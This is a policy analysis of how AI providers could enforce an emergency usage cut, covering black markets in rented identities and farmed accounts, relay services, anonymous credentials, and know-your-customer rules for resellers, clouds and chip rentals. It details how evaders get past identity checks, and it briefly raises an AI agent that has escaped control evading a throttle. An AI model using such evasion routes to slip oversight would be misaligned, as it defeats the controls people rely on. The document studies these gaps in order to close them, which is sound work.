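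A ban costs the buyer more than the check does. Suppose each check costs $20 and only one account in three survives it. If the provider asks for identification before taking payment, a working account costs the buyer $260 on average, $60 for three checks and $200 for the first month. If the provider charges for the month first and gives no refunds, the buyer pays $220 for each of the three attempts, or $660. Checking after payment therefore deters paying evaders more, but it also takes more money from honest customers whom the provider bans by mistake. It is no better at deterring someone who uses a stolen card.

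Buyers take other risks too. Inc. Russia points out that they usually don't know whose identity documents the seller used, so they can't pass a second check without the seller's help, which some sellers refuse in advance to give. A previous owner may also still have access to the account, including the buyer's documents and source code.

### A trade that began with crypto exchanges

Cryptocurrency exchanges introduced identity checks years before AI companies did, and a trade in evading them developed. Cheng traces the trade to at least 2019, when Chinese reporters watched an investor in Beijing pay 600 yuan (about $90) for someone else's documents to qualify for a token sale on the exchange Binance. In 2021 a researcher at the security company ZeroFox described a group that offered freelancers $5–10 for each successful check. By 2024 recruiters in Indonesian Facebook groups were offering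 25,000–30,000 rupiah to verify accounts at Bybit, another exchange.

Cheng notes that even the higher Indonesian offer was about 98% below what the Beijing buyer had paid. That overstates the fall in price, because it compares a worker's pay with a customer's price. Customers now pay about $10–20 for the cheaper Claude checks, so a fall of roughly 80–90% seems more likely, if the two services are comparable at all.

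When Anthropic began asking for identity documents, brokers could send the orders to people who already had experience verifying accounts. The broker who gives bulk rates told Cheng that mostly the same people abroad did both jobs. A man who travelled with one recruiting team wrote on X that his contacts had been in the same village the year before, verifying Bybit accounts.

If a throttle made an 80% cut, evaders would need about 240,000 extra accounts for every million the provider has, in the low case. At $20 each, getting them all through identity checks would cost $4.8 million, compared with $48 million for one month of $200 subscriptions. Recruiting enough people would be harder than paying for the checks. If each recruiter brought in 20 people, as the Indonesian student did, brokers would need 12,000 recruiters. Checking every new account could therefore slow farming in the first days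 of a throttle, even though each borrowed identity is cheap, but it would not stop evaders from using accounts that sellers had verified in advance.

### What the Russian surveys can support

In November the Russian IT blogger Sergei Ris polled 410 people about Claude. According to Inc. Russia, 50 of the 76 who had shown Russian documents had lost access (66%), as had 16 of the 33 who had shown foreign documents (48%). With groups this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in eleven. The foreign documents may also have belonged to emigrants, dual citizens or hired strangers, and these groups could have lost access at quite different rates.

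Answering the poll was voluntary, and people who have just lost an account have more reason to answer a poll about bans. If only a quarter of the people who showed Russian documents lost access, but they were six times as likely to respond as those who kept it, the poll would still show a loss rate of about 67%. So the result is decent evidence that a Russian passport sometimes passes and often fails, but not of the failure rate.

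Another November poll, on the Russian technology site Habr, had 297 respondents. Among those who connected through their own private server abroad, 71% reported bans, compared with 65% of those who used other ways around the restrictions. Inc. Russia takes this as a reason to doubt that a private server helps. Another possible explanation is that people who set up their own server use Claude more heavily and so attract more checks.

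Ivan Kopylov of MWS AI said that fewer than 5% of the Russian users whom Anthropic asked for identification had passed, according to Vedomosti. That is much lower than in Ris's poll, where 26 of the 76 people who showed Russian documents (34%) kept their access. Both figures could be right if most people who are asked never send a document. If one in seven did and a third of those kept their accounts, about 5% of everyone asked would pass. Kopylov also excluded Russians living abroad, whom the poll may have included. His estimate draws on industry contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying users, according to CNews, so self-selection probably affects it too.

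### Stronger checks

Several measures could add to what a document and one selfie establish.

| Measure | Real person? | No other account? | Same person using it? | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document and one selfie | Yes, barring forgery | No | At that moment | Partly |
| One account per document | Yes, barring forgery | Mostly | At that moment | Partly |
| Repeated selfies | Yes, barring forgery | No | At each check | Partly |
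| Hardware-bound passkey | No | No | Same device, not same person | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes | Yes, for each issuer | No | Only if the credential includes it |
| Anonymous rate limit | Depends on the issuer | Extra accounts add no quota | No | Only if the credential includes it |

Of the measures providers could take with their existing technology, allowing only one account per identity document would limit farming the most. Liu could no longer verify seven accounts with one passport and would have to hire six other people. But Anthropic accepts three kinds of document, so a person with a passport, a driving licence and an identity card might still get three accounts unless the company also compared names and birth dates.

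OpenAI's 90-day rule was weaker because a document could be used again after 90 days. If OpenAI still accepted documents from accounts it had closed, a relay that has to open 200 accounts a day could keep reusing about 18,000 documents. Under a permanent rule, the relay would need the documents of 73,000 new people every year.

A strict one-account rule would also affect people who keep separate accounts for home and work, which Anthropic's phone rule currently allows. During a throttle, the provider could apply a single quota to all accounts verified with the same identity document. Extra accounts would then provide no extra usage, and nobody would have to choose which one to close.

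Requiring repeated selfies makes an account harder to sell, because the original holder has to come back for each one. Paying the holder $1.60 a time would add about $7 a month for weekly selfies and about $49 for daily ones, still much less than the subscription. But the seller would have to find the same person each time, perhaps in a village in another time zone. If the provider allowed ten minutes to respond, a relay with 20,000 accounts would need thousands of people on call. Honest users would also miss the deadline when asleep or in a meeting, and a company's software can't take a selfie.

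Sellers have partly adapted to this problem. The shop that charges $20 for a check also rents out accounts by the month, at $80 for Claude Pro and $180 for Max. According to someone on X, the customer and the person who registered the account can both use it. This arrangement presumably keeps the registered person available if Anthropic asks for another selfie.

Okta argues that hardware-bound passkeys, which stay on the device that created them, can't be farmed, shared or created in bulk, but concedes that they won't stop a determined person from opening an account. But many ordinary passkeys synchronise between a person's devices through Apple's or Google's password manager, and some can be shared with family members, so a provider would have to demand proof from the manufacturer that the key never leaves the hardware.

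That proof usually doesn't identify the device. To protect privacy, manufacturers commonly give the same certificate to batches of at least 100,000 devices. The provider learns that a key is in a genuine phone or security key, but can't tell whether two accounts use the same device, so a person with one phone could create several accounts by hand. Passkeys would still help against stolen passwords, automated sign-ups, and people who sell a login but want to keep their phone. They would hardly affect a relay's customers, who never log in to the provider.

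### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a way to show that an account holder is a distinct person without revealing their identity. An issuer, such as a government office, checks each person once and gives them one credential, which contains a secret that stays on their device. When the person signs up for a service, the device proves that it holds a valid credential and gives the service a pseudonym calculated from the secret and the service's name.

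A person always gets the same pseudonym at a given service, so the provider would recognise a second account. The person's pseudonym at another company is different, and the two companies can't match them, even with the issuer's help. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single authority decides who counts as a person online. But having several issuers weakens the limit, because one person could have four accounts with a provider that accepts credentials from four issuers if the issuers don't compare their records.

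Per-service pseudonyms also leave a gap in a throttle that covers several companies. Someone who had used up their allowance at Anthropic could use a full allowance at Google, and neither company would know. A common pseudonym for all providers would solve this, but it would also let the providers combine their records of everything the person asked.

Cryptographers have a better tool for limiting total use. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a credential that a person can use anonymously at most n times in each period. In a simplified version, the device calculates a serial number for each use from its secret, the date and a counter i. It then proves that i lies between 1 and n, without revealing i or the secret. On the (n + 1)th use, the person has to reuse a counter value, which produces a serial number the verifier has already seen, and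 the verifier refuses the request. The serial numbers look random, and nobody can tell which ones belong to the same person.

If all providers checked one shared list of used serial numbers, the limit would apply to each person's total use, and opening more accounts would not raise it. A government could then allow each person 100 requests a day across all participating companies in normal times and 20 during a throttle, without a central record of who asked what.

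Requests to AI models vary enormously in size, so counting them is a crude way to measure usage. *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, a proposal that Schlesinger and Katz drafted in 2025, lets a person anonymously hold a balance, spend part of it and keep the rest. This is closer to a quota on the tokens a model processes than to a limit on the number of requests.

Neither design alone makes chatbot use anonymous. The provider can still link requests by the conversation they contain, and a card payment reveals the customer's name. The scheme mainly prevents the quota system from becoming another source of personal data. It suits individuals better than companies, which may need millions of requests a day, so providers would have to verify companies in other ways.

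People can also rent out credentials, just as they rent out passports. World, which Sam Altman co-founded, issues a credential after scanning a person's irises. In 2023 CoinDesk reported a black market for these credentials in China. A rate limit of n per credential would still cap total usage at n times the number of people with credentials, so renting would weaken the limit in the same way as sharing a subscription.

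No large AI provider appears to require such a credential today. Issuers would need months or years to enrol enough people, so a provider couldn't introduce one on the first day of a throttle.

### What the checks cost individuals

A document check creates a collection of face and passport images that criminals would like to steal, and a victim can't replace a face the way they can a passport. Anthropic leaves the images with Persona, so fewer companies store them, but the risk of theft remains. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers may have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users through an outside contractor. SC Media notes that users have also criticised Persona's data retention and its connection to the investor Peter Thiel.

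Identifying customers without asking for documents doesn't necessarily protect their privacy. Yekaterina Okuneva, a product manager at MWS AI, suspects that Anthropic recognises banned Russians when they open new accounts. She suggests that an interrupted VPN connection may reveal their real network address, and that their files contain other clues, such as rouble amounts, tax numbers and an employer's name (SecurityLab's *Цифровое досье вместо паспорта* (2026)). Looking for clues in files and conversations would mean examining far more of a customer's life than a passport shows, though SecurityLab says there is no public evidence that Anthropic uses private conversations in this way.

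Some people have no document to offer. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people lacked official proof of identity. Anthropic doesn't accept temporary or expired papers, which could exclude others, such as refugees or people waiting for a new passport. A provider that suddenly demanded identification from everyone in an emergency would also have to deal with checks that fail because of blurry photos and broken phone cameras. If 1% of 10 million customers failed for reasons like these, 100,000 people would need help at once.

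The October checks also seem to have excluded eligible people. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Anthropic serves New Zealand, and its regional policy doesn't mention citizenship, but he says the company banned him as soon as he uploaded his Russian passport. It had charged him for a subscription two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia with Russian documents reported the same.

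These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic didn't comment on them. The user in Georgia published his notice, which mentions "a large number of signals" but no particular violation. Its wording closely resembles that of the notice Anthropic sent to Belo, the Latin American company it suspended by mistake, so it is probably a standard letter that gives little information about his case.

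A check like this can treat honest users worse than evaders. For example, a Russian in New Zealand who shows his own passport may lose his account, while someone in Moscow who rents an Indonesian's identity may keep theirs. A second request can also fail for technical reasons. EconoTimes reports that some users couldn't change their selected document type and that the support pages kept redirecting them. Some users who reported new prompts in November said they had had paid access for at least a year, and others said the prompts had interrupted their programming work.

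Villagers who rent out their identities take a risk for about a dollar. If the buyer uses the account for fraud or hacking, Persona's records would show the villager's name and face. Brokers may also keep copies of the documents and reuse them, for instance to open accounts at crypto exchanges. Bagong Suyanto, an Indonesian sociologist, told Cheng that informal workers often don't ask who is paying, especially when the sum is small.

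Under a rule of one account per document, someone who had sold their only verification would also be unable to open a Claude account of their own, and a ban on the buyer might apply to the seller for years. A provider could reduce this harm by letting people reclaim their identity with a new selfie, which would close the buyer's account and give the original holder a new one. Brokers might then buy another verification from the same people, so the provider would have to limit how often anyone could reclaim an identity.

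## Know-your-customer duties for resellers, cloud platforms and compute providers

A company can pass an identity check honestly and still hide most of the people who use its account. Suppose a firm registers with its business number and its director's passport, then lets 50,000 strangers send requests through its API key. The provider has verified only the director, so a quota for each verified person would apply to the 50,000 strangers as if they were one person.

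Know-your-customer (KYC) duties require a bank to identify both the person who signs the form and the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer), and to ask what the account is for. The bank keeps monitoring the customer afterwards, because owners can sell a company or start using its account for something else. If the customer handles other people's money, the bank may also need to know how carefully the customer checks those people.

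Knowing who owns each business customer and what the customer says it will use the service for would help an AI provider enforce a throttle. Ownership records show whether five customers are really one. The provider can also compare a customer's traffic with its stated purpose. A ten-person accounting firm that sends as many requests as a popular app, for example, is probably reselling access.

### Accounts inside other accounts

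Some small cryptocurrency exchanges serve their customers through an account at a larger exchange, which is known as nesting. The larger exchange can treat the smaller one as a single corporate client and never vet the smaller one's customers, according to ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists.

One of its cases began in 2022, when a Dutchman sent about $1.5 million of his family's savings to a fake investment adviser. Analysts traced the money to a wallet, the equivalent of a bank account, at HTX, a large exchange. HTX revealed the wallet's owner, another exchange called Kyrrex, only in November 2023, after a Dutch judge ordered it to. Nearly $10 billion worth of bitcoin passed through that wallet between February 2022 and July 2025.

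A further court order required Kyrrex to identify the customers involved, and Kyrrex began supplying names within hours. It eventually named 29 people, but some had given false addresses, including one in a city that doesn't exist, and their accounts were already empty. Kyrrex says it follows the law and rejects being described as a nested exchange.

A relay's account at an AI provider is nested in much the same way. Asking the relay for its customers' names would take too long in an emergency, and many of the names might be false. But the provider can limit a reseller's account without identifying its users, just as HTX could have frozen the whole wallet without knowing who was behind it. The provider first has to recognise that the account belongs to a reseller.

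Traffic patterns help only partly with this. Anthropic's Clio system, which looks for patterns across accounts and conversations, once found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Qian argues that such patterns are much harder to see when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and sends them through different relay accounts. This problem is harder still for a throttle, because most of the requests it has to count really are innocent.

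### OpenAI's approval rule for resellers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require anyone who operates a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, to get the company's approval first. This covers a website that sells API keys. An app that only uses a model to power its own features, such as a tutoring app, doesn't need approval on that basis. A support chatbot that will also write software appears to be exempt too, although visitors can use it almost as if they had direct access.

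Relays that depend on farmed accounts are unlikely to apply for approval, so the rule helps against them mainly by simplifying enforcement. A provider can't easily tell a relay from an authorised aggregator by its traffic. But once OpenAI has a list of approved resellers, it can ban an account for unapproved reselling without also having to prove that the operator used false names or stolen cards.

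界面新闻's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026) reports that approved resellers must have safeguards consistent with OpenAI's, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) takes coordination to mean that a user banned by one reseller should not be able to continue at another. A reseller can label requests with a safety identifier, which lets OpenAI tell end users apart without learning who they are.

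According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI can block an identifier from further GPT-5 requests after a clear violation, and currently uses these blocks for risky biological or chemical activity. OpenAI relies on its business customer to stop the blocked person from opening a new account. A reseller that doesn't do this, or that invents identifiers, creates the same multiple-account problem within its own service.

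Suppose an approved reseller has 10,000 customers who normally use 1 unit each, and OpenAI limits each customer identifier to 0.2 units. Total use should fall from 10,000 units to 2,000. But if the reseller reports 50,000 identifiers for the same customers, they can still use all 10,000 units. Capping the reseller's total use at 2,000 units would prevent this, regardless of how many identifiers it reported. Identifiers are still useful for sharing that allowance fairly among customers, provided the reseller is honest.

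Some resellers are large enough for such a cap to matter. 虎嗅网 describes a relay, launched in May 2026, that lets customers log in and pay anonymously with cryptocurrency. By early July it claimed more than 2 million users and a peak of 18.69 billion tokens in one day. That is only about 9,300 tokens per registered user, so most of them were probably inactive, and some of the tokens came from other companies' models. But a cap on this relay could still affect more use than banning thousands of individual accounts. 虎嗅网 expects that the relay will have to change its anonymous design or stop offering OpenAI's models.

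Approval could also give customers a reason to avoid unapproved sellers. *Your Agent Is Mine*, a study cited by 虎嗅网, tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to take cloud credentials planted by the researchers as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. If customers moved to a few approved aggregators, a provider would have fewer resellers to contact in an emergency. 虎嗅网 suggests that the approval requirement could also protect the leading aggregators from competition, though they would depend on OpenAI for prices and risk standards.

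OpenAI used to make developers register their applications for prior review, but replaced this requirement in November 2022 with a mix of automated and manual monitoring. Reviewing only resellers is a much smaller job. The published policy doesn't specify how long approval takes or what evidence of ownership an applicant must supply.

So far, the US government has mostly treated relays as part of the dispute over distillation. A White House memo of 23 April 2026 warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns by Chinese entities that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Qian argues that the memo wrongly treats a public market, which also serves students, professors and hobbyists, as something a few laboratories built. If she is right, measures aimed only at laboratories would leave most relay customers with access. CyberScoop reported on 22 October that a House bill would provide for federal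 guidance. Guidance can help providers that already want to find resellers, but it normally can't compel others to look for them.

### Who checks a cloud customer

Anthropic decides who may use Claude through Amazon's cloud, and its regional policy covers cloud customers. But Amazon opens the accounts, takes the payments and sees where connections come from, so it holds most of the records that would reveal a violation. The two companies therefore have to divide the checking between them, and it is unclear from the outside how they do so.

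OpenAI's approval rule isn't limited to resellers that buy directly from OpenAI, so a reseller that gets the models from a cloud platform seems to need approval too. 虎嗅网 interprets the rule that way. Read literally, the rule would also cover the cloud platforms themselves, since they give their customers direct access. But OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) says that existing agreements, and any express permissions in them, still apply. Amazon and Microsoft presumably have such permissions.

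This division would slow a throttle that depended on ownership. If a Chinese group used Claude through three Singapore subsidiaries, each on a different cloud, each cloud provider would see one local company, and Anthropic might see only the usage each provider reported. To link the subsidiaries, somebody would have to ask all three providers who owned their customer.

Qian notes that Singapore had the world's highest Claude use per person in April 2026. Foreign groups that buy through local subsidiaries may account for some of this, but Singapore also has a large technology sector of its own. Without ownership records, the figure is only weak evidence of such buying.

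### Renting the chips instead

Customers who reach an AI provider's usage limits can rent chips and run an open-weight model themselves. The know-your-customer duty then falls on the company that owns the chips.

The first detailed proposals for KYC at this level were mainly about training. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies check customers who rent enough computing power to develop a frontier model, keep records on them and report high-risk cases to the government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a related duty to report on foreign customers.

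In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners. The cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

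A high threshold works better for training than for inference. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks, which a cloud company is unlikely to overlook. But inference can run on many small, separate groups of chips, each well below a threshold meant for training.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, returned to the subject in November 2026 with an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, dates the rule to 15 November. The rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that publication was scheduled for 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

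The rule addresses a gap in chip export controls. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. These are companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China and Russia.

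The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The threshold applies to one data centre, or to several that share their work. A data centre that starts serving restricted companies after the chips have arrived also needs permission, and one already providing them with significant computing power has 90 days to get a licence.

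Even 750 chips can do a lot of inference, although WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. If each chip generated 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, together they would produce about 1.9 trillion tokens in thirty days, as much as about 110 API accounts running nonstop at Anthropic's lowest standard output limit for Opus 5.5. The real speed depends heavily on the model, but a restricted company could clearly rent enough chips for a large team of programmers without reaching the threshold.

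The rule also extends KYC beyond the exporter's own customer. National Law Review reports that BIS expects an exporter to keep records of the data centre's own checks, including whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control its customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale. This puts pressure on data centres that BIS can't easily inspect, because they risk losing their supply of chips.

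It is less clear whether the rule covers API calls. The rule covers computing power that an intermediary provides to or for a restricted company. WilmerHale reads the customer checks as extending to a permitted customer that may be training or providing AI models for a restricted one. A Singapore firm that rents chips, runs an open-weight model and sells a Chinese company access to it could therefore come under the rule, even though the Chinese company never rents a chip.

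The threshold is hard to apply to ordinary API use because, unlike a company that rents 800 chips, an API customer shares chips with thousands of others. If a customer's requests took up 1% of a data centre with 10,000 chips, that might count as access to 100 chips, well below the threshold. BIS might also add together the use of every restricted company at the same data centre, as WilmerHale's summary suggests. But National Law Review's summary refers to access for "a company", which suggests that each company's use would be counted separately.

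The rule would probably miss many relay customers in any case. It applies to companies, so it seems not to cover a programmer who buys access privately. It also controls hardware sent abroad, so it appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, even when they process a request from Shanghai.

The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service wasn't subject to export controls. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it the power to restrict such services but didn't become law. WilmerHale therefore finds it unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. BIS's announcement describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

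National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports, with open scepticism, that BIS maintains it has barred these rentals since October 2023. The bureau's May 2025 guidance was narrower. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it treated training a model for a Chinese company as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, but did not prohibit it in every case.

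The rule would help a throttle most through the records it produced. Licences and 90-day deadlines are far too slow for an emergency, but a data centre that had already established who owned its customers could limit each owner's total use as soon as it received an order.

### Cato's objection and a reply

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in November 2026 that broad KYC mandates for AI would do more harm than good. Its main evidence comes from banking. It reports that in one year, American bank-reporting rules cost $59 billion to comply with and produced 28 million reports on customers, but led to only 275 investigations by the tax authority. That is about 100,000 reports per investigation, although other agencies may use the reports too.

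Cato expects AI companies to have the same difficulty telling dangerous customers from ordinary ones. Someone testing a rural hospital's security and a member of a ransomware gang might both ask a model to map the same kind of network. Asking them why would not help the provider tell them apart, because the criminal would lie. To avoid penalties for missing someone, providers would report every borderline case. The providers' records would also be a valuable target for hackers, because they would show which companies were investigating which weaknesses.

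American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000. To avoid this, some customers split their deposits into smaller sums, and Congress made that a crime. Cato also points out that the AI equivalent, spreading work over accounts, providers and privately run open-weight models, is cheaper and harder to detect.

The best reply is that a throttle needs much less information than the scheme Cato criticises. A provider that wants to cut everyone's use by 80% needs to know which accounts share an owner and which belong to resellers. It can hold that information without keeping descriptions of anyone's work, and it doesn't have to decide whether a customer is a hospital's security tester or a criminal.

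A throttle can also tolerate some lying. Even if evaders with 6% of demand escaped it completely, an 80% cut to everyone else would still remove about three-quarters of all use. A scheme to catch criminals, by contrast, fails if the criminals lie, however many honest customers it identifies.

This reply doesn't help if the throttle is meant to stop one dangerous user or an AI agent that has escaped control, because that user or agent may be among the evaders. It also doesn't answer Cato's concern that small companies would find the paperwork harder than their larger competitors would. Providers could begin by checking resellers, cloud platforms and the largest customers, but any size threshold would encourage some companies to split themselves up to stay below it. Counting the combined usage of companies with a common owner would discourage this, at least where the owner hadn't hidden the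 connection.

Cato accepts KYC where a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. In a recent precedent, the White House asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* describes the government approving each customer individually.

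A throttle could also use an approved list, but reviewing customers takes time. At ten minutes each, one reviewer would need about 42 hours for 250 customers and 167 hours for 1,000. A government could realistically approve a few hundred essential users this way in the first days, but not the millions of individuals who depend on these services.

### What a provider can do within hours

Some measures need only the records that companies already have.

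| Measure | Route it closes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze sign-ups at providers, clouds and approved resellers | Opening new accounts in bulk | Accounts opened earlier, and relays that put new customers on old accounts |
| Lower unverified accounts first | Accounts opened without identification | Accounts verified with a borrowed identity |
| Cap each reseller as one customer | Adding or inventing customers behind a known reseller | Relays that the provider hasn't recognised |
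| Pause large new chip rentals | Moving quickly to an open-weight model on rented chips | Existing rentals, privately owned chips and foreign clouds that don't take part |

Lowering limits for unverified accounts first could affect most honest customers, because Anthropic seems to have asked only some of its users for identification. If 95% of accounts were unverified, the measure would be almost the same as lowering everyone's limits. It would also favour evaders who had already bought verified accounts. A provider could make it fairer by counting a long-standing business contract, or several years of ordinary payments, as partial verification.

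Capping a reseller also affects its honest customers, including small companies that use an aggregator to simplify their billing. If a hospital's software depends on the aggregator, the hospital can't ask the AI provider for an exception, because the provider may not know the hospital exists. The aggregator would have to pass the request on and set aside part of its own allowance. Resellers with good records could do this quickly, but an anonymous reseller couldn't tell a hospital from someone pretending to be one.

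The cap should be based on the reseller's use before the emergency. Otherwise a small reseller could take on the customers of every capped competitor. For the same reason, the provider has to apply the cap across all the reseller's accounts, including any it holds through a cloud platform.

### What has to exist beforehand

| Preparation | Route it closes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership records for business customers | Splitting use among openly owned subsidiaries | Owners who hide behind someone else's name |
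| One limit per owner | Opening several company accounts at one provider | Accounts at other providers |
| Shared company identifiers | Using a separate allowance at each participating provider | Individuals, and providers that don't take part |
| Throttle terms in reseller and cloud contracts | Resellers and clouds that delay or dispute the cut | Relays with no contract |

Per-owner limits need a clear rule about who counts as the owner. Only one party can own more than half of a company, so a majority rule puts each company in at most one group. But a company owned equally by three partners would belong to no group, so the partners could set up as many such companies as they liked. A 25% threshold would catch them, but then a company could have up to four owners, and the provider would have to decide whose allowance the company used. One workable rule would be to group companies that the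 same people jointly control, even if none of them has a majority.

Providers could identify companies by the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators already use for organisations that take part in financial transactions. If Anthropic, OpenAI and the cloud platforms recorded it for their large customers, they could recognise the same company without comparing payment cards or conversations. Subsidiaries have their own codes, so the providers would still need ownership records to link them. Competitors that compared customer lists might also breach competition law, so a regulator or independent body might have to do the matching.

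Many small companies have no such code, and individuals can't get one for private use. Providers could start with their largest business customers, whose use adds most to the total. For individuals, they would need something like the anonymous credentials that cryptographers have proposed, which would take much longer to introduce.

Contracts are probably the easiest way to prepare for an emergency throttle, because OpenAI now has to review its resellers anyway. It could approve only resellers that name someone who can respond at any hour, report total use by the hour and agree to reduce it within a fixed time when asked. It could also test a reseller by lowering its cap for an hour when demand is low. If the reseller's usual traffic then reappeared under accounts with no declared connection to it, OpenAI would have found part of an undeclared account pool before an emergency.
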